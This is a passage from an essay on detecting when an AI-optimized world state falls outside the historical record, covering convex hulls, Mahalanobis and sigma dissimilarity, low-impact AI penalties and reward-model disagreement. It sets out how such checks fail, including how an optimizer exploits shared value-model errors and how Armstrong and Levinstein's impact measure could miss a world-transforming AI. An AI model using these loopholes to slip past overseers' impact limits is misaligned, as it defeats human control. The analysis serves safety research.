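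Measuring distance from the centre can also mislead. If the record has one cluster of poor countries and one of rich ones, the centre lies in the gap between them, and a state there scores as perfectly familiar even though no country has been like it. Using the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any single record is safer. A single correlation also describes only a straight-line relationship, whereas life expectancy tends to rise steeply with income among poor countries and slowly among rich ones.

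### The convex hull

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every recorded point, and it doesn't require the records to form an oval cloud. With one feature, it is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points, and with three, the shape of shrink wrap. The hull always fits inside the box formed by the features' separate ranges, and it usually leaves out the corners, where values are extreme in combinations nobody has recorded.

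Statisticians had long accepted the convex hull as a way to tell interpolation from extrapolation, but King and Zeng found no research that applied it to problems with many variables. The number of faces on a hull can grow roughly as n to the power k/2, for n records and k features. With 1,000 records and ten features, that is on the order of a million billion faces. After listing them, one would still have to work out which side of each one a new point is on.

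King and Zeng avoid building the hull. A point is inside it exactly when the point is a weighted average of the records, so it is enough to find out whether suitable weights exist:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ = x, with every weight at least 0 and all the weights adding up to 1.

This is a linear programming problem with nothing to maximize, and ordinary software solves it quickly. King and Zeng report that it takes seconds even with very large numbers of variables.

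Three invented records show how the test works.

| Record | Poverty rate | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | $40,000 |
| B | 20% | $20,000 |
| C | 60% | $4,000 |

A country with 20 per cent poverty and an average income of $26,000 is inside the hull, because it is half of A plus a quarter each of B and C. The proposed country, with no poverty and an income of $10,000, is outside the hull, although both countries pass the box test. Only A has no poverty, so a weighted average with no poverty must put all its weight on A and have A's income of $40,000.

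King and Zeng's main example concerns democracy. Their data cover countries year by year and include form of government, trade, infant mortality, population density, the share of people in the military and the effectiveness of the legislature. They found that if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 with everything else unchanged, it would have been outside the hull. A fully democratic Saudi Arabia in the same year is also outside. An autocratic Poland in 1990 and a fully democratic Hungary in 1989 are both inside. The result for Poland fits opinion at the time, when many people thought the country might become an autocracy.

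They then switched every full democracy in the data to autocracy, and every autocracy to full democracy. Of the 5,814 imagined cases, only 28.4 per cent were inside the hull, including 53 per cent of the switched democracies but only 18 per cent of the switched autocracies. All 5,814 would have been inside a box, because each combines a country's own recorded values with a form of government recorded elsewhere. Changing any one thing about a country to a value that another country already has would also give a case inside the box, so a box is useless for judging such proposals.

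The hull can still include unfamiliar states, because it covers any gap in the middle of the data, such as the one between a cluster of poor countries and a cluster of rich ones. King and Zeng recommend checking Gower's distance as well. Even for the switched cases inside the hull, only about 8 per cent of the records were nearby on average. An outlier also stretches the hull, as it does a box, and King and Zeng assume that analysts have already removed outliers. For world states, removing them means deciding which parts of history don't count as familiar.

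### How often combinations are new

Ecologists use the climates where a species lives now to predict where else it could live, so they need to know how often climate variables form a new combination while each stays within its known range. *Predicting to new environments* (2012) warns that such combinations are easy to overlook and may explain why different methods give different predictions for the same place.

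*Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) introduced a tool that scores the two kinds of novelty separately. It first measures how far each feature lies outside its recorded range. The R implementation *extrapolation novelty* divides each distance by the width of that feature's range and adds up the results. According to *r.exdet*, a version for the free mapping software GRASS, an older index used only the feature furthest outside its range. That index would give a country slightly outside the range on five features the same score as a country slightly outside on one.

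If a place is within every range, the tool divides its Mahalanobis distance from the centre by the largest such distance in the reference set. A ratio above 1 means that the combination is new. If the most extreme record in the income and life expectancy example had a distance of 4, the country at 6.7 would be a new combination and the one at 1.5 would not. The tool also identifies the feature most responsible. For a new combination, this is the feature whose removal reduces the Mahalanobis distance most. This would help people overseeing an AI, because "unfamiliar, mainly because of income" is easier to discuss than a number alone.

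Mesgaran and colleagues tried the tool on *Acacia cyclops*, an Australian shrub introduced to many other countries. Worldwide, 10,785 points were within the recorded range of every climate variable, but 6,617 of them (61 per cent) had new combinations of values, which a range check alone would have missed.

The proportion can be far lower. *Extrapolation vignette*, a guide to using the tool on surveys of sperm whales, compares 5,285 squares of the north-west Atlantic with the parts that ships had surveyed. Only 65 squares were outside the surveyed range of at least one variable, and another 45 had a new combination of values. This is probably because the surveys covered much of the same sea, while the shrub's records had to represent the whole planet. A world that an AI has extensively redesigned is probably more like the shrub's case.

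The whale example also shows that a feature can cause most of the new combinations while seldom leaving its own range. Water productivity was the main cause in 39 of the 45 squares with new combinations, but in only 6 of the 65 squares where a feature was outside its range.

Climate scientists find that a place's combination of conditions can become historically unusual before any single variable does. Mahony and Cannon (2018), in *Wetter summers can intensify departures from natural variability in a warming climate*, examined summer temperature and rainfall in six climate models. Where hot summers have usually been dry, a summer that is both hotter and wetter is more unusual than its temperature or rainfall alone would suggest. On about 23 per cent of land (9 to 34 per cent, depending on the model), large departures from historical conditions were markedly more common when the two variables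 were judged together than when either was judged alone.

*Multivariate climate departures have outpaced univariate changes across global lands* finds that, from 1958 to 2017, climate variables taken together moved away from past conditions faster than they did individually, and attributes this to the way the variables normally vary together. In most places, evaporation from the land falls when the shortage of water grows. Across 22 per cent of the globe, most of the combined trend came from changes in which the two moved in the same direction. Similarly, a country could become quite unlike any earlier one while every social indicator stays within its old range.

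### What novelty does to predictions

Chen, Liang and Feng, in *Quantifying uncertainties of ecological forecasting under climate change*, tested whether predictions hold up in new combinations of features, using simulated data with known answers. They wrote three formulas for calculating an outcome from three features. The simplest is a weighted sum of the features, another includes a squared term, and the most complicated also includes the product of two features. They trained models on 1,000 points from each formula, then tested them on data in which one feature had moved beyond its training range, the correlation between two features had changed, or both. They also varied the strength of correlation in the training data and used two types of model, which made 2,394 set-ups, and ran each one 1,000 times.

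Prediction errors doubled when a feature moved by about 0.4 of its original range, or when a correlation changed by more than 0.9, for example from 0.9 to slightly below zero. So a change in correlation can increase errors as much as a moderate move outside the range, but only if the change is drastic. Large moves outside the range increased errors far more than any change in correlation did. The two effects didn't simply add up, because moving a feature outside its range partly masked the effect of the changed correlation.

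The detailed results fit the example of the three value models. Changed correlations hardly mattered when the formula was simple and the features had been only weakly correlated in training, because the models could then learn each feature's contribution separately. They mattered most when the formula was complicated and the features had been strongly correlated. People's judgements of a society are presumably not a simple sum (a high income is worth less to someone who is dying), and many social indicators are strongly correlated. If so, world states are closer to the conditions in which changed correlations mattered most.

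The type of model also mattered. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary regression with random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees. When the training correlations were below 0.7, regression's errors stayed below double for moves of up to 0.6 of the range, while those of random forests did so only up to about 0.3. A random forest gives much the same answer however far a point lies past the edge of its data. But Chen and colleagues gave the regression the right form of equation, which nobody has for human values. The figures of 0.4 and 0.9 also come from particular formulas, so they can't simply be reused as thresholds for world states.

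### When an optimizer picks the point

In those experiments the researchers chose the test conditions, whereas an AI that optimizes a value model would choose its own and tend to pick ones where the model is wrong. The nearest evidence comes from work on optimizing a learned prediction. Researchers train a model on past cases, then have a program search for the option with the best predicted result. They have planned food baskets for the World Food Programme and chemotherapy for stomach cancer this way, often confining the search to a region near the data.

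Zhu and Burer (2025), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, compared several such regions on problems with known answers. They did 37,800 runs on seven difficult mathematical functions with 2 to 10 variables, varying the sampling method, the number of samples, the noise and the type of model. One of their measures, the gap between the predicted and true results at the point the optimizer chose, is close to what worries people about Goodhart's law.

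With the box's median error set at 1.00, the hull's ranged from 0.42 to 1.03, depending on the function and the sampling method. In six of the fourteen groups of runs it was within 5 per cent of the box's, so the hull was often hardly worth the extra work. However, Zhu and Burer drew the variables independently, so their data formed no long, thin clouds and left fewer empty corners for the hull to cut off. The advantage would probably be larger with strongly correlated features, such as income and life expectancy. In a further test with 20 variables the hull's error was only 0.09, although with very many variables the hull can exclude almost every new case.

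Zhu and Burer also propose an extended hull, which adds the observed outcome to each record as a coordinate. A state and its predicted outcome must then lie together within the hull of past states and their actual outcomes. They illustrate this with the curve (x − 1.75)², where lower is better and the best point is x = 1.75. The model is a straight line fitted to records at x = 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. Within the ordinary hull, which here is the range from 1 to 3, the optimizer picks x = 1, where the line predicts 0.09 but the recorded outcome is 0.56. The extended hull rules out this prediction because it is lower than any outcome the hull allows at x = 1. The optimizer moves to about 1.37, where the line predicts 0.28 and the true value is 0.14.

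For world states, the added coordinate would be how people judged past conditions. That would deal with Steiner's overrated meal, as long as no past meal had a rating near 1,000.

The extended hull usually reduced the prediction error further, but it was often worse at predicting how good the best available option was. The table gives the median of each error, again scaled so that the box's is 1.00.

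| Test | Prediction error at the chosen point: hull | Extended hull | Error about the best achievable result: hull | Extended hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven functions, 2 to 10 variables | 0.42 to 1.03 | 0.06 to 1.02 | 0.36 to 1.49 | 0.15 to 1.54 |
| One function, 20 variables | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Simple constrained problem, 5 variables | 0.90 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| The same problem, 10 variables | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 1.22 |
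| Prices for two products | 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 10.81 |

The 1.02 comes from a function called Peaks with evenly spread samples, where the extended hull did not reduce even the prediction error. In the pricing problem, the extended hull led to prices about 17 times as far from the best ones as the box did. Zhu and Burer still prefer it there, because the prices chosen within the box or the ordinary hull broke a limit on total demand by much more. Adding a small margin around the extended hull doesn't reliably help. On one function, a margin of 5 per cent of the width of the search area raised the prediction error from 0.09 to 0.83, although a small margin helped slightly on a few others.

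In a case study of avocado prices in eight American regions, predicted profit fell when the optimizer had to stay closer to the data. With only a price cap of $2, the optimizer set the price at the cap in seven regions, far from most of the sales data, and predicted a weekly profit of $45.8 million. The prediction fell to $39.5 million within the box, $38.0 million within the hull and $32.5 million within a version of the extended hull. Nobody tested the prices, so we don't know how much of the $13 million difference between the highest and lowest predictions would have been earned.

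The extended hull has another drawback for an AI that is supposed to improve the world. If people's ratings are one of the coordinates, no permitted state can have a predicted rating above the highest on record. The AI could bring poor countries up to the best conditions people have already known, but it couldn't choose a future that it expected people to like better than any past one.

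## How the number of variables changes the verdict

The examples so far have used two or three features, but a description of a whole society would need many more, and a long list can make almost any state look new. Suppose a country has 99 years of records and its underlying conditions are not changing, so next year is one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the 100 years is equally likely to have the highest value of a given feature, and likewise the lowest, so next year has a 2 per cent chance of setting a record on that feature. If the features are independent, the chance that next year sets no records is 82 per cent with ten features, 13 per cent with 100, and about two in a billion with 1,000. An AI that had to keep 1,000 such features within their recorded ranges would almost certainly fail, even if it did nothing.

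### How many records a long list needs

The convex hull of the records is stricter than a set of ranges, so new states start falling outside it with fewer variables. Mathematicians study this by counting how many random points in a simple shape are needed before their hull covers most of it, so that a new random point will probably fall inside. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, give the known answers for two shapes in d dimensions, which are about 2.14ᵈ points for a cube and about d to the power d/2 for a ball. These are limits for large d, so they are only rough estimates when there are fewer variables.

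| Features | Points needed in a cube | Points needed in a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 4 million | 10 trillion |
| 30 | 8 billion | 14 billion trillion |

A record of 200 countries over 75 years has 15,000 entries. By these formulas, that is enough for about 12 features if the data fill a cube and 8 if they fill a ball. Correlations between the features don't help unless they are perfect, because they flatten the records, the hull and the new points together.

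Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, give a much smaller number for the ball, 2^(d/2)/d. They take it from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi, but that theorem is about whether any point in a sample lies inside the hull of the others, not whether a new point does. Until a sample has roughly 2^(d/2) points, it is likely that none of them lies inside the hull of the others. A new point has little chance of falling inside the hull until the sample is far larger than that. With 30 features, 2^(d/2) is about 33,000, so a record of 15,000 states could well contain none that lies inside the hull of the others.

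Real data behave much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues used three standard image collections, each split into a training set and a test set, so the test images are about as ordinary as the training ones. A neural network turned each image into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Collection | Training images | Inside with 10 features | With 20 | With 30 |
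|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The exact shares depend on the choice of features, especially for the digits, but with every choice tested they fell steeply as the number of features grew. When the features were random mixtures of the original pixels, the share for ImageNet fell from 81 per cent with 10 features to 22 per cent with 30.

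The length of a list of variables can matter even when a few underlying facts determine everything on it. Using artificial data, Balestriero and colleagues found that this depends on whether the relationships are linear. Adding features made no difference when the data lay in a flat four-dimensional space, but the sample needed grew exponentially with the number of features when the data followed a curve, even though a single number determined each point's position on it.

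The simplest example I can construct describes each country by only its income and the logarithm of its income. Every country then lies on a curve, and any straight line between two points on the curve passes below it. A country with an income of $15,000 is therefore outside the hull of countries with $14,000 and $16,000, and adding more countries does not change this unless one has an income of exactly $15,000. Including the logarithm makes every new income unfamiliar, even though it adds no information.

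Compressing the list into a two-dimensional map doesn't solve the problem either. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to map the corners of an eight-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others, but on the maps many appeared to be surrounded by them.

They conclude that falling outside the hull is a poor predictor of whether a model will do well, since image models perform very well on test images that are nearly always outside it. That seems right for ordinary new cases. But their test images came from the same sources as the training images, whereas an optimizer selects for cases where the model is wrong. In Zhu and Burer's experiments, where an optimizer chose the points, staying inside the hull often reduced the errors. So the hull can be useful for constraining an optimizer even if it is a poor test of whether a state is strange.

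### A dispute in political science

Political scientists argued about the same problem after King and Zeng proposed the hull as a check on historical what-if questions. In 2008 Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides objected that the check was too strict. They simulated data with randomly assigned treatment, so that treated and untreated cases came from the same population, and then asked what would have happened if each case's treatment had been reversed. These questions required no extrapolation beyond the population, yet more of the imagined cases fell outside the hull as the sample shrank and the number of variables grew.

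King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that even 1,000 cases are very few when there are ten variables. If each variable has just ten groups of values, it would take 10 billion cases to put one in each combination. They reran the simulation and measured how far each case was from its nearest match in the other group. The distance grew as they added variables and shrank as they added cases, so the hull result reflected a real shortage of comparable cases. They concluded that counterfactuals are harder to infer when they depart further from the facts and on more variables.

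They also rejected judging extrapolation by the population instead of the data. Suppose the recorded values of a variable are 0, 1 and 3, and someone wants a prediction for 200. If the population follows a Poisson distribution, which allows every whole number from zero up, 200 is within the population and Sambanis and Michaelides would see no extrapolation. If the population follows a bell curve, which has no ends, no value would ever count as extrapolation. Researchers also hardly ever know the population.

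King and Zeng seem to me to win the argument about prediction.

The hull shows where an answer depends on the choice of model rather than on nearby data. But Sambanis and Michaelides had reason to question it as a measure of strangeness, because their imagined cases were no odder than the real ones. If each record were removed in turn and most fell outside the hull of the rest, then finding an AI's proposed future outside the hull would give us almost no information about that future in particular.

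King and Zeng add that researchers must choose the variables before they use the hull. This requirement matters a great deal for world states, because adding a variable that nobody uses to judge a society, such as the average length of street names, would push more futures outside the hull.

### Correcting for the length of the list

Mahalanobis distance also grows with the number of features. *Effects of dimensionality on distance and probability density in climate space* (2014), a blog post, shows this with a map of coastal British Columbia. The map combined ten climate variables to show each place's distance from the average climate of one ecological zone, in standard deviations of year-to-year variation. Most of the zone was more than 2 standard deviations from its own average. With one variable, most of the zone's years from 1951 to 2010 were within 1 standard deviation of their average,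 but with ten variables none were.

The squared distance is a sum with one term per independent direction of variation, and each term averages 1 for ordinary cases. With d features, the squared distance therefore averages d, and a typical distance is about √d. If the features follow a bell curve, 68 per cent of cases are within a distance of 1 when there is one feature, but only 39 per cent when there are two.

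The post suggests dividing the distance by √d. Colin Mahony, a climate researcher, and colleagues later developed a more exact correction called sigma dissimilarity. Mahony and Cannon explain that it starts from the squared Mahalanobis distance. The chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squares like this one, gives the share of ordinary cases that would be closer to the centre. The method then finds how many standard deviations from the mean would enclose the same share if there were only one feature. Here are the results for a state at a Mahalanobis distance of 4.

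| Features | Ordinary cases farther out | Sigma dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.03% | 3.6 |
| 8 | 4% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 72% | 0.4 |

With one feature, the state is on the border of what climate scientists call extreme novelty, but with 20 features it is closer to the centre than most ordinary cases.

Correcting for the number of variables never changes which of two states is farther away if both are measured on the same variables. The correction matters when someone applies a threshold or compares distances based on different numbers of variables. *Climate analogs can catalyze cross-regional dialogs for US specialty crop adaptation* uses it to match the future climates of 680 farming counties with the past climates of 3,001 counties, once by temperature and rainfall and once by five measures that matter to crops, such as the length of the frost-free season. The finding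 in *Multivariate climate departures have outpaced univariate changes across global lands* also needs a similar correction, because an uncorrected distance over several variables would be larger than a distance over one even if nothing unusual had happened.

Corrected measures still show substantial novelty. Mahony's team projected that by the end of this century, novel climates would cover 7 per cent of North America under a moderate emissions scenario and 40 per cent under a high one. They also projected that 80 per cent of the continent's ecological regions under the moderate scenario, and 99 per cent under the high one, would have a novel climate somewhere at low elevation. The share of regions is much higher than the share of land because a region counts if any place in it has a novel climate. Similarly, a longer list of features is more likely to contain a record.

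*Novel and disappearing climates in the global surface ocean* maps both the Mahalanobis distance and sigma dissimilarity, using temperature, acidity and the availability of a mineral that many sea creatures need for their shells. By sigma dissimilarity, the corrected measure, no part of the ocean surface became extremely novel between 1800 and 2000. The projected share by 2100 is 10.3 per cent under the moderate scenario and 81.9 per cent under the high one. Because the ocean did change between 1800 and 2000, the zero for that period suggests that the measure does not flag every change as extreme.

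Far from the record, however, the numbers depend heavily on the assumed bell curve. In the ocean study, sigma dissimilarity stops at 8.29 because the computer can't represent smaller probabilities, so all states beyond that point get the same score. Estimates become unreliable well before then. A departure of 3 sigma should happen about once in 370 years, and Mahony and Cannon think even very large samples of simulated climate can't support estimates of larger ones. They therefore count the years that exceed 2 sigma instead of averaging the sizes of the departures. Social records are much shorter than their simulations, which ran to 780 years for one climate model. If someone calculated that a world without cancer was 7 sigma from the record, the figure would mostly reflect the assumed shape of the curve.

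### When one large change disappears

A drawback of the correction is that a large change in one feature counts for less as the number of features grows. The 2014 blog post simulates this with two groups of points that differ by 3 standard deviations in one feature and not at all in the others. As the number of features rises, the two groups' distances from the centre become almost the same.

Suppose one feature, such as the cancer death rate, moves 6 standard deviations from its mean, while every other feature sits an ordinary 1 standard deviation from its mean and the features are uncorrelated. The squared distance is 36 + 9 = 45 with ten features and 36 + 99 = 135 with 100. But sigma dissimilarity falls from 6.0 when the death rate is the only feature to 4.7 with ten features, 2.5 with 100 and 1.2 with 1,000. Someone could therefore make a cure for cancer count as familiar by adding enough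 irrelevant features.

Even two features can cause some dilution. Mahony and Cannon found that where temperature and rainfall were unrelated and rainfall had no trend, the share of unusual years was up to 10 percentage points lower for the two together than for either alone, depending on how much the temperature had changed.

### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, want the longest list possible, even though these results make a short list look safer. This is the proposal with billions of features that Naiff and Goel describe. The list might include air pressure, share prices, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of these variables, and that each added variable makes a loophole harder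 to find, because the AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once. The variables don't need careful definitions. For example, the closing value of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire, whatever that wire carries in other possible worlds.

The AI then maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R is its impact and μ is the weight on impact. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact with an enormous score. To define R, they sort possible worlds into cells, where two worlds share a cell if they have the same value on every variable. Then

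R = the largest value of |P(cell | AI on) − P(cell | AI off)| over all cells.

The baseline is the world in which the AI never came on, for instance because the signal to start it failed. The formula uses the past only as evidence for forecasts. This avoids the problem of scarce records, since the AI compares two forecasts and can consider possible worlds that nobody has seen. A record-breaking harvest or a new drug therefore counts as impact only if the AI makes it more or less likely.

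Using the historical record as the baseline would turn the formula into a measure of familiarity, but it would also bring back the shortage in its worst form. With billions of variables, every past year would have its own cell and every future year would fall into an empty one, so a quiet year and a catastrophe would score as equally unfamiliar.

The formula has a problem even with its own baseline, because probability is spread over so many cells that each has almost none. Take 100 independent yes-or-no features, each with a 60 per cent chance of "yes" if the AI is off. If the AI lowers that chance to 40 per cent for one feature, the largest difference for any cell is 0.6⁹⁹ × 0.2. If it does so for all 100, the largest difference is almost exactly 0.6⁹⁹ × 0.6. The penalty for reversing the odds on every feature is therefore only three times the penalty for reversing them on one, and the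 ratio stays at three with a billion features. Raising μ doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties equally. The formula does penalize an AI that makes one particular future nearly certain, which may be the case Armstrong and Levinstein fear most, but it can miss an AI that transforms the world and leaves the details unpredictable.

They mention that softer versions of the formula might also work. One option is to add up the differences over all cells and halve the total, which gives a score between 0 and 1. In the example with 100 features, reversing the odds on one feature scores 0.2 and reversing them on all scores about 0.96, which is much more sensible. But with a billion features, moving each chance from 60 to 60.01 per cent scores 0.999, so the score barely distinguishes a slight change to everything from a complete transformation.

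Naiff and Goel describe a version that takes the largest difference in any single feature, which works better as the number of features grows. If the features follow a bell curve and the AI system's overseers accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the alarm threshold has to be 2 standard deviations for one feature, 3.5 for 100 and 6.6 for a billion. A very large change in one feature would still set off the alarm, however many features there are. But this version can't detect new combinations of ordinary values, and things like share prices jump by large amounts far more often than they would if they followed a bell curve.

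A successful cure for cancer would also set off the alarm unless the designers exempted the result they wanted. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to do this. Without an exemption, the designers could start with a very high μ and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no setting that is both useful and safe, because the AI could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

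Most of the billions of variables also have little to do with what people value. If Io began to rotate faster, that would be good evidence that a machine was out of control, but it wouldn't make anyone less sure how to judge life on Earth. A long, varied list is therefore better suited to detecting a powerful AI than to finding where people's judgement becomes unreliable. Another proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein comes closer to the second purpose. It replaces the physical variables with a large set of utility functions, chosen to include nearly everything people might care about, and checks whether turning the AI on would much change the expected value of any of them.

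## Choosing features by what human judgement depends on

One way to shorten the list of features is to count only those that people's judgement depends on. This would keep incomes and death rates and drop the length of street names and the rotation of Io. A theorem about disagreement between models gives this proposal some support. But using this method requires knowing what people's judgement depends on, which is close to knowing their values.

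### How far two judgements can drift apart

King and Zeng wanted to know how much a prediction depends on the choice of statistical model. Their proof covers any two models that fit the same data about equally well, including two value models. Suppose the models rate a state x as g₁(x) and g₂(x), and let x* be a familiar state, such as the average of the record. King and Zeng assume that the models agree at x*. They also assume that the ratings have maximum rates of change, L₁ and L₂, so moving from x* to x changes the first rating by at most L₁ × distance and the second by at most L₂ × distance.

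The gap between the two ratings of x is the sum of three differences:

g₁(x) − g₂(x) = [g₁(x) − g₁(x*)] + [g₁(x*) − g₂(x*)] + [g₂(x*) − g₂(x)].

The size of a sum is never more than the sizes of its parts added together. The first part is at most L₁ × distance, the middle part is about zero because the models agree at x*, and the last part is at most L₂ × distance. Therefore

size of the disagreement at x ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from x to x*.

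Suppose two value models rate countries out of 100 and give the same rating to a country with 200 cancer deaths per 100,000 people. Each model's rating changes by at most 0.05 points for each change of one death per 100,000. A country with no cancer deaths is 200 away, so the models' ratings of it can differ by at most (0.05 + 0.05) × 200 = 20 points. They differ by that much only if one rating rises by 10 points and the other falls by 10. A model's rating might fall if it had learned from the record that cancer deaths are common where people live long enough to get cancer. If both ratings rise by 10 points, the models still agree exactly, although the country is just as far from the record.

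The inequality is therefore only an upper bound. It guarantees that the models nearly agree about states close to the record, but they may also agree about distant states. The guarantee assumes that the fixed rates hold all the way out to x, which nobody can check because the record shows how ratings change only where there are records. King and Zeng's assumption also rules out abrupt changes in rating, so it doesn't fit a person who thinks that any slavery makes a society unacceptable, whose rating will change abruptly when the number of slaves goes from none to one.

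One can refine the bound by giving each feature its own rate. If a₁ₖ and a₂ₖ are the most that the two ratings can change per unit of feature k, then

size of the disagreement at x ≤ the sum over all features of (a₁ₖ + a₂ₖ) × |xₖ − x*ₖ|.

This distance weights each feature in proportion to its effect on judgement. If neither model responds to the length of street names, both rates are zero and the feature adds nothing to the distance, however much it changes. The choice of units doesn't affect the distance either, because measuring income in cents instead of dollars makes every gap a hundred times larger but every rate a hundred times smaller.

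In *Species distribution model predictability doesn't always decline under novel temperature conditions*, Allyn, Brodie and colleagues invented two cold-blooded sea animals, one resident and one migratory, and specified how each responds to temperature. They used real sea temperatures off California and the north-eastern United States to simulate where the animals would live, then trained models on data from 1985 to 2004 and tested them on data from 2005 to 2020. Predictions generally got worse as conditions became more novel, starting even before the new conditions were distinguishable from the old. But they sometimes improved when the novel temperatures were near the animal's optimum.

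The same could happen with values. The first person cured of a fatal disease had an unprecedented experience, but hardly anyone would struggle to say whether it was good.

### Measuring disagreement directly

If disagreement is what matters, one can measure it directly, without choosing a distance rule. Several value models rate the same state, and the standard deviation of their ratings serves as the measure of unfamiliarity. For Steiner's overrated meal, the standard deviation across ten models is about 299 points. The choice of features still matters, because a model can respond only to what is in its input.

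Reward models are the nearest things to value models that engineers have tested. A reward model learns from choices that people or another AI made between pairs of answers, and then scores new answers. Developers use the scores to train chatbots. Even reward models with the same training differ somewhat. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten that started from the same small language model and learned from the same preference data. They gave the same answers different scores on tests of chat, safety and reasoning, and the differences weren't only that some models gave higher scores throughout. Since some disagreement is normal, a useful measure would have to look for more than the usual amount.

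Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, tested whether disagreement between models predicts mistakes. They trained five models on separate parts of a dataset to predict which of two answers is better, then tested them on 37,614 comparisons involving new questions. The models' average verdict was right 92.0 per cent of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement, and 59.4 per cent of the time, not far above chance, in the tenth with the most. Disagreement is only a rough guide to individual cases, because a randomly chosen wrong verdict has more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one only 67 per cent of the time. The study took its correct verdicts from another language model, not from people.

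Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models against each other, one to write answers that are hard to dispute and the other to write rival answers that make the five judges disagree. The share of comparisons above a high-disagreement threshold rose from 10.0 to 33.7 per cent, but the judges' error rate over all comparisons fell from 34.3 to 19.4 per cent. A threshold set on ordinary cases may therefore mean something different on cases that a program has optimized.

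Disagreement also seems to track unfamiliarity, though the evidence comes from models that predict text. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared groups of similar language models, some of which differed only in their random starting points. In their comparison across subjects, the models disagreed more about chess games, music notation, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than about ordinary web text. Disagreement fell by roughly 17 to 37 per cent for each tenfold increase in model size. If the same holds for value models, a disagreement threshold chosen for small models will flag fewer states when developers replace them with larger ones.

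Distance from the training data and disagreement between reward models may even move in opposite directions. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained a language model at three levels of caution and scored its answers with three reward models. The more cautious versions gave answers closer to the reward models' training data, but the reward models disagreed about them slightly more. This is weak evidence, since there were only three settings and the paper elsewhere attributes its results to answers being farther from the data.

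Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, come closer to the disagreements that concern Steiner. They wrote more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as a request for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve chatbots from four companies replied, and another model scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The chatbots disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

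OpenAI had published detailed rules for its models, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the replies with them. Where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, all five replies broke the rules or were doubtful in 9.7 per cent of cases, against 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. Many of these requests involved rules that contradict each other or can be read in several ways. Disagreement therefore helped to find places where the rules give no clear answer. However, AI systems judged whether replies broke the rules, and any two of these judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time.

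### When all the models make the same mistake

A group of value models can agree and be wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation using only the models' ratings can reveal a mistake they all share. Leaving aside constant differences in generosity, one can write each rating as

rating = true quality + shared error + the model's own error.

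Comparing the models cancels the first two terms, so disagreement depends only on the last. If every model rates a state at 90, its true quality may be 90 with no shared error, or 30 with a shared error of 60. The ratings are the same either way. (For Steiner, who denies that there is a true value, the corresponding problem is a group that leaves out some reasonable way of judging the state.)

Afrin and Shihab also work out how far an optimizer can exploit such errors. They consider a program that generates K options and chooses the one with the highest average rating. If the errors are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve with variance v, the chosen option's rating exceeds its true quality on average by at most

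√(2v × ln K),

plus any constant error that affects all the options. If the average rating is typically off by 5 points, the limit is about 15 points with 100 options and 26 points with a million. Adding more models reduces the part of v that comes from their separate errors, but not the part they share.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of reward models average out to zero, a system trained on their average approaches the best achievable result as the number of models grows. With n models, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves it. But developers often build all the models in a group from the same base model, and such models tend to share mistakes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues likewise found that language models disagree less the more training they share before they split.

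Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If they had made mistakes independently, the expected number would be less than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (about 9 per cent).

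Kohli summarizes this as an effective number of independent votes, k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise it above 2.6. These are tests of language, and mistakes about values could be more or less correlated. But value models that all learn from people's judgements of past societies have an obvious source of shared error.

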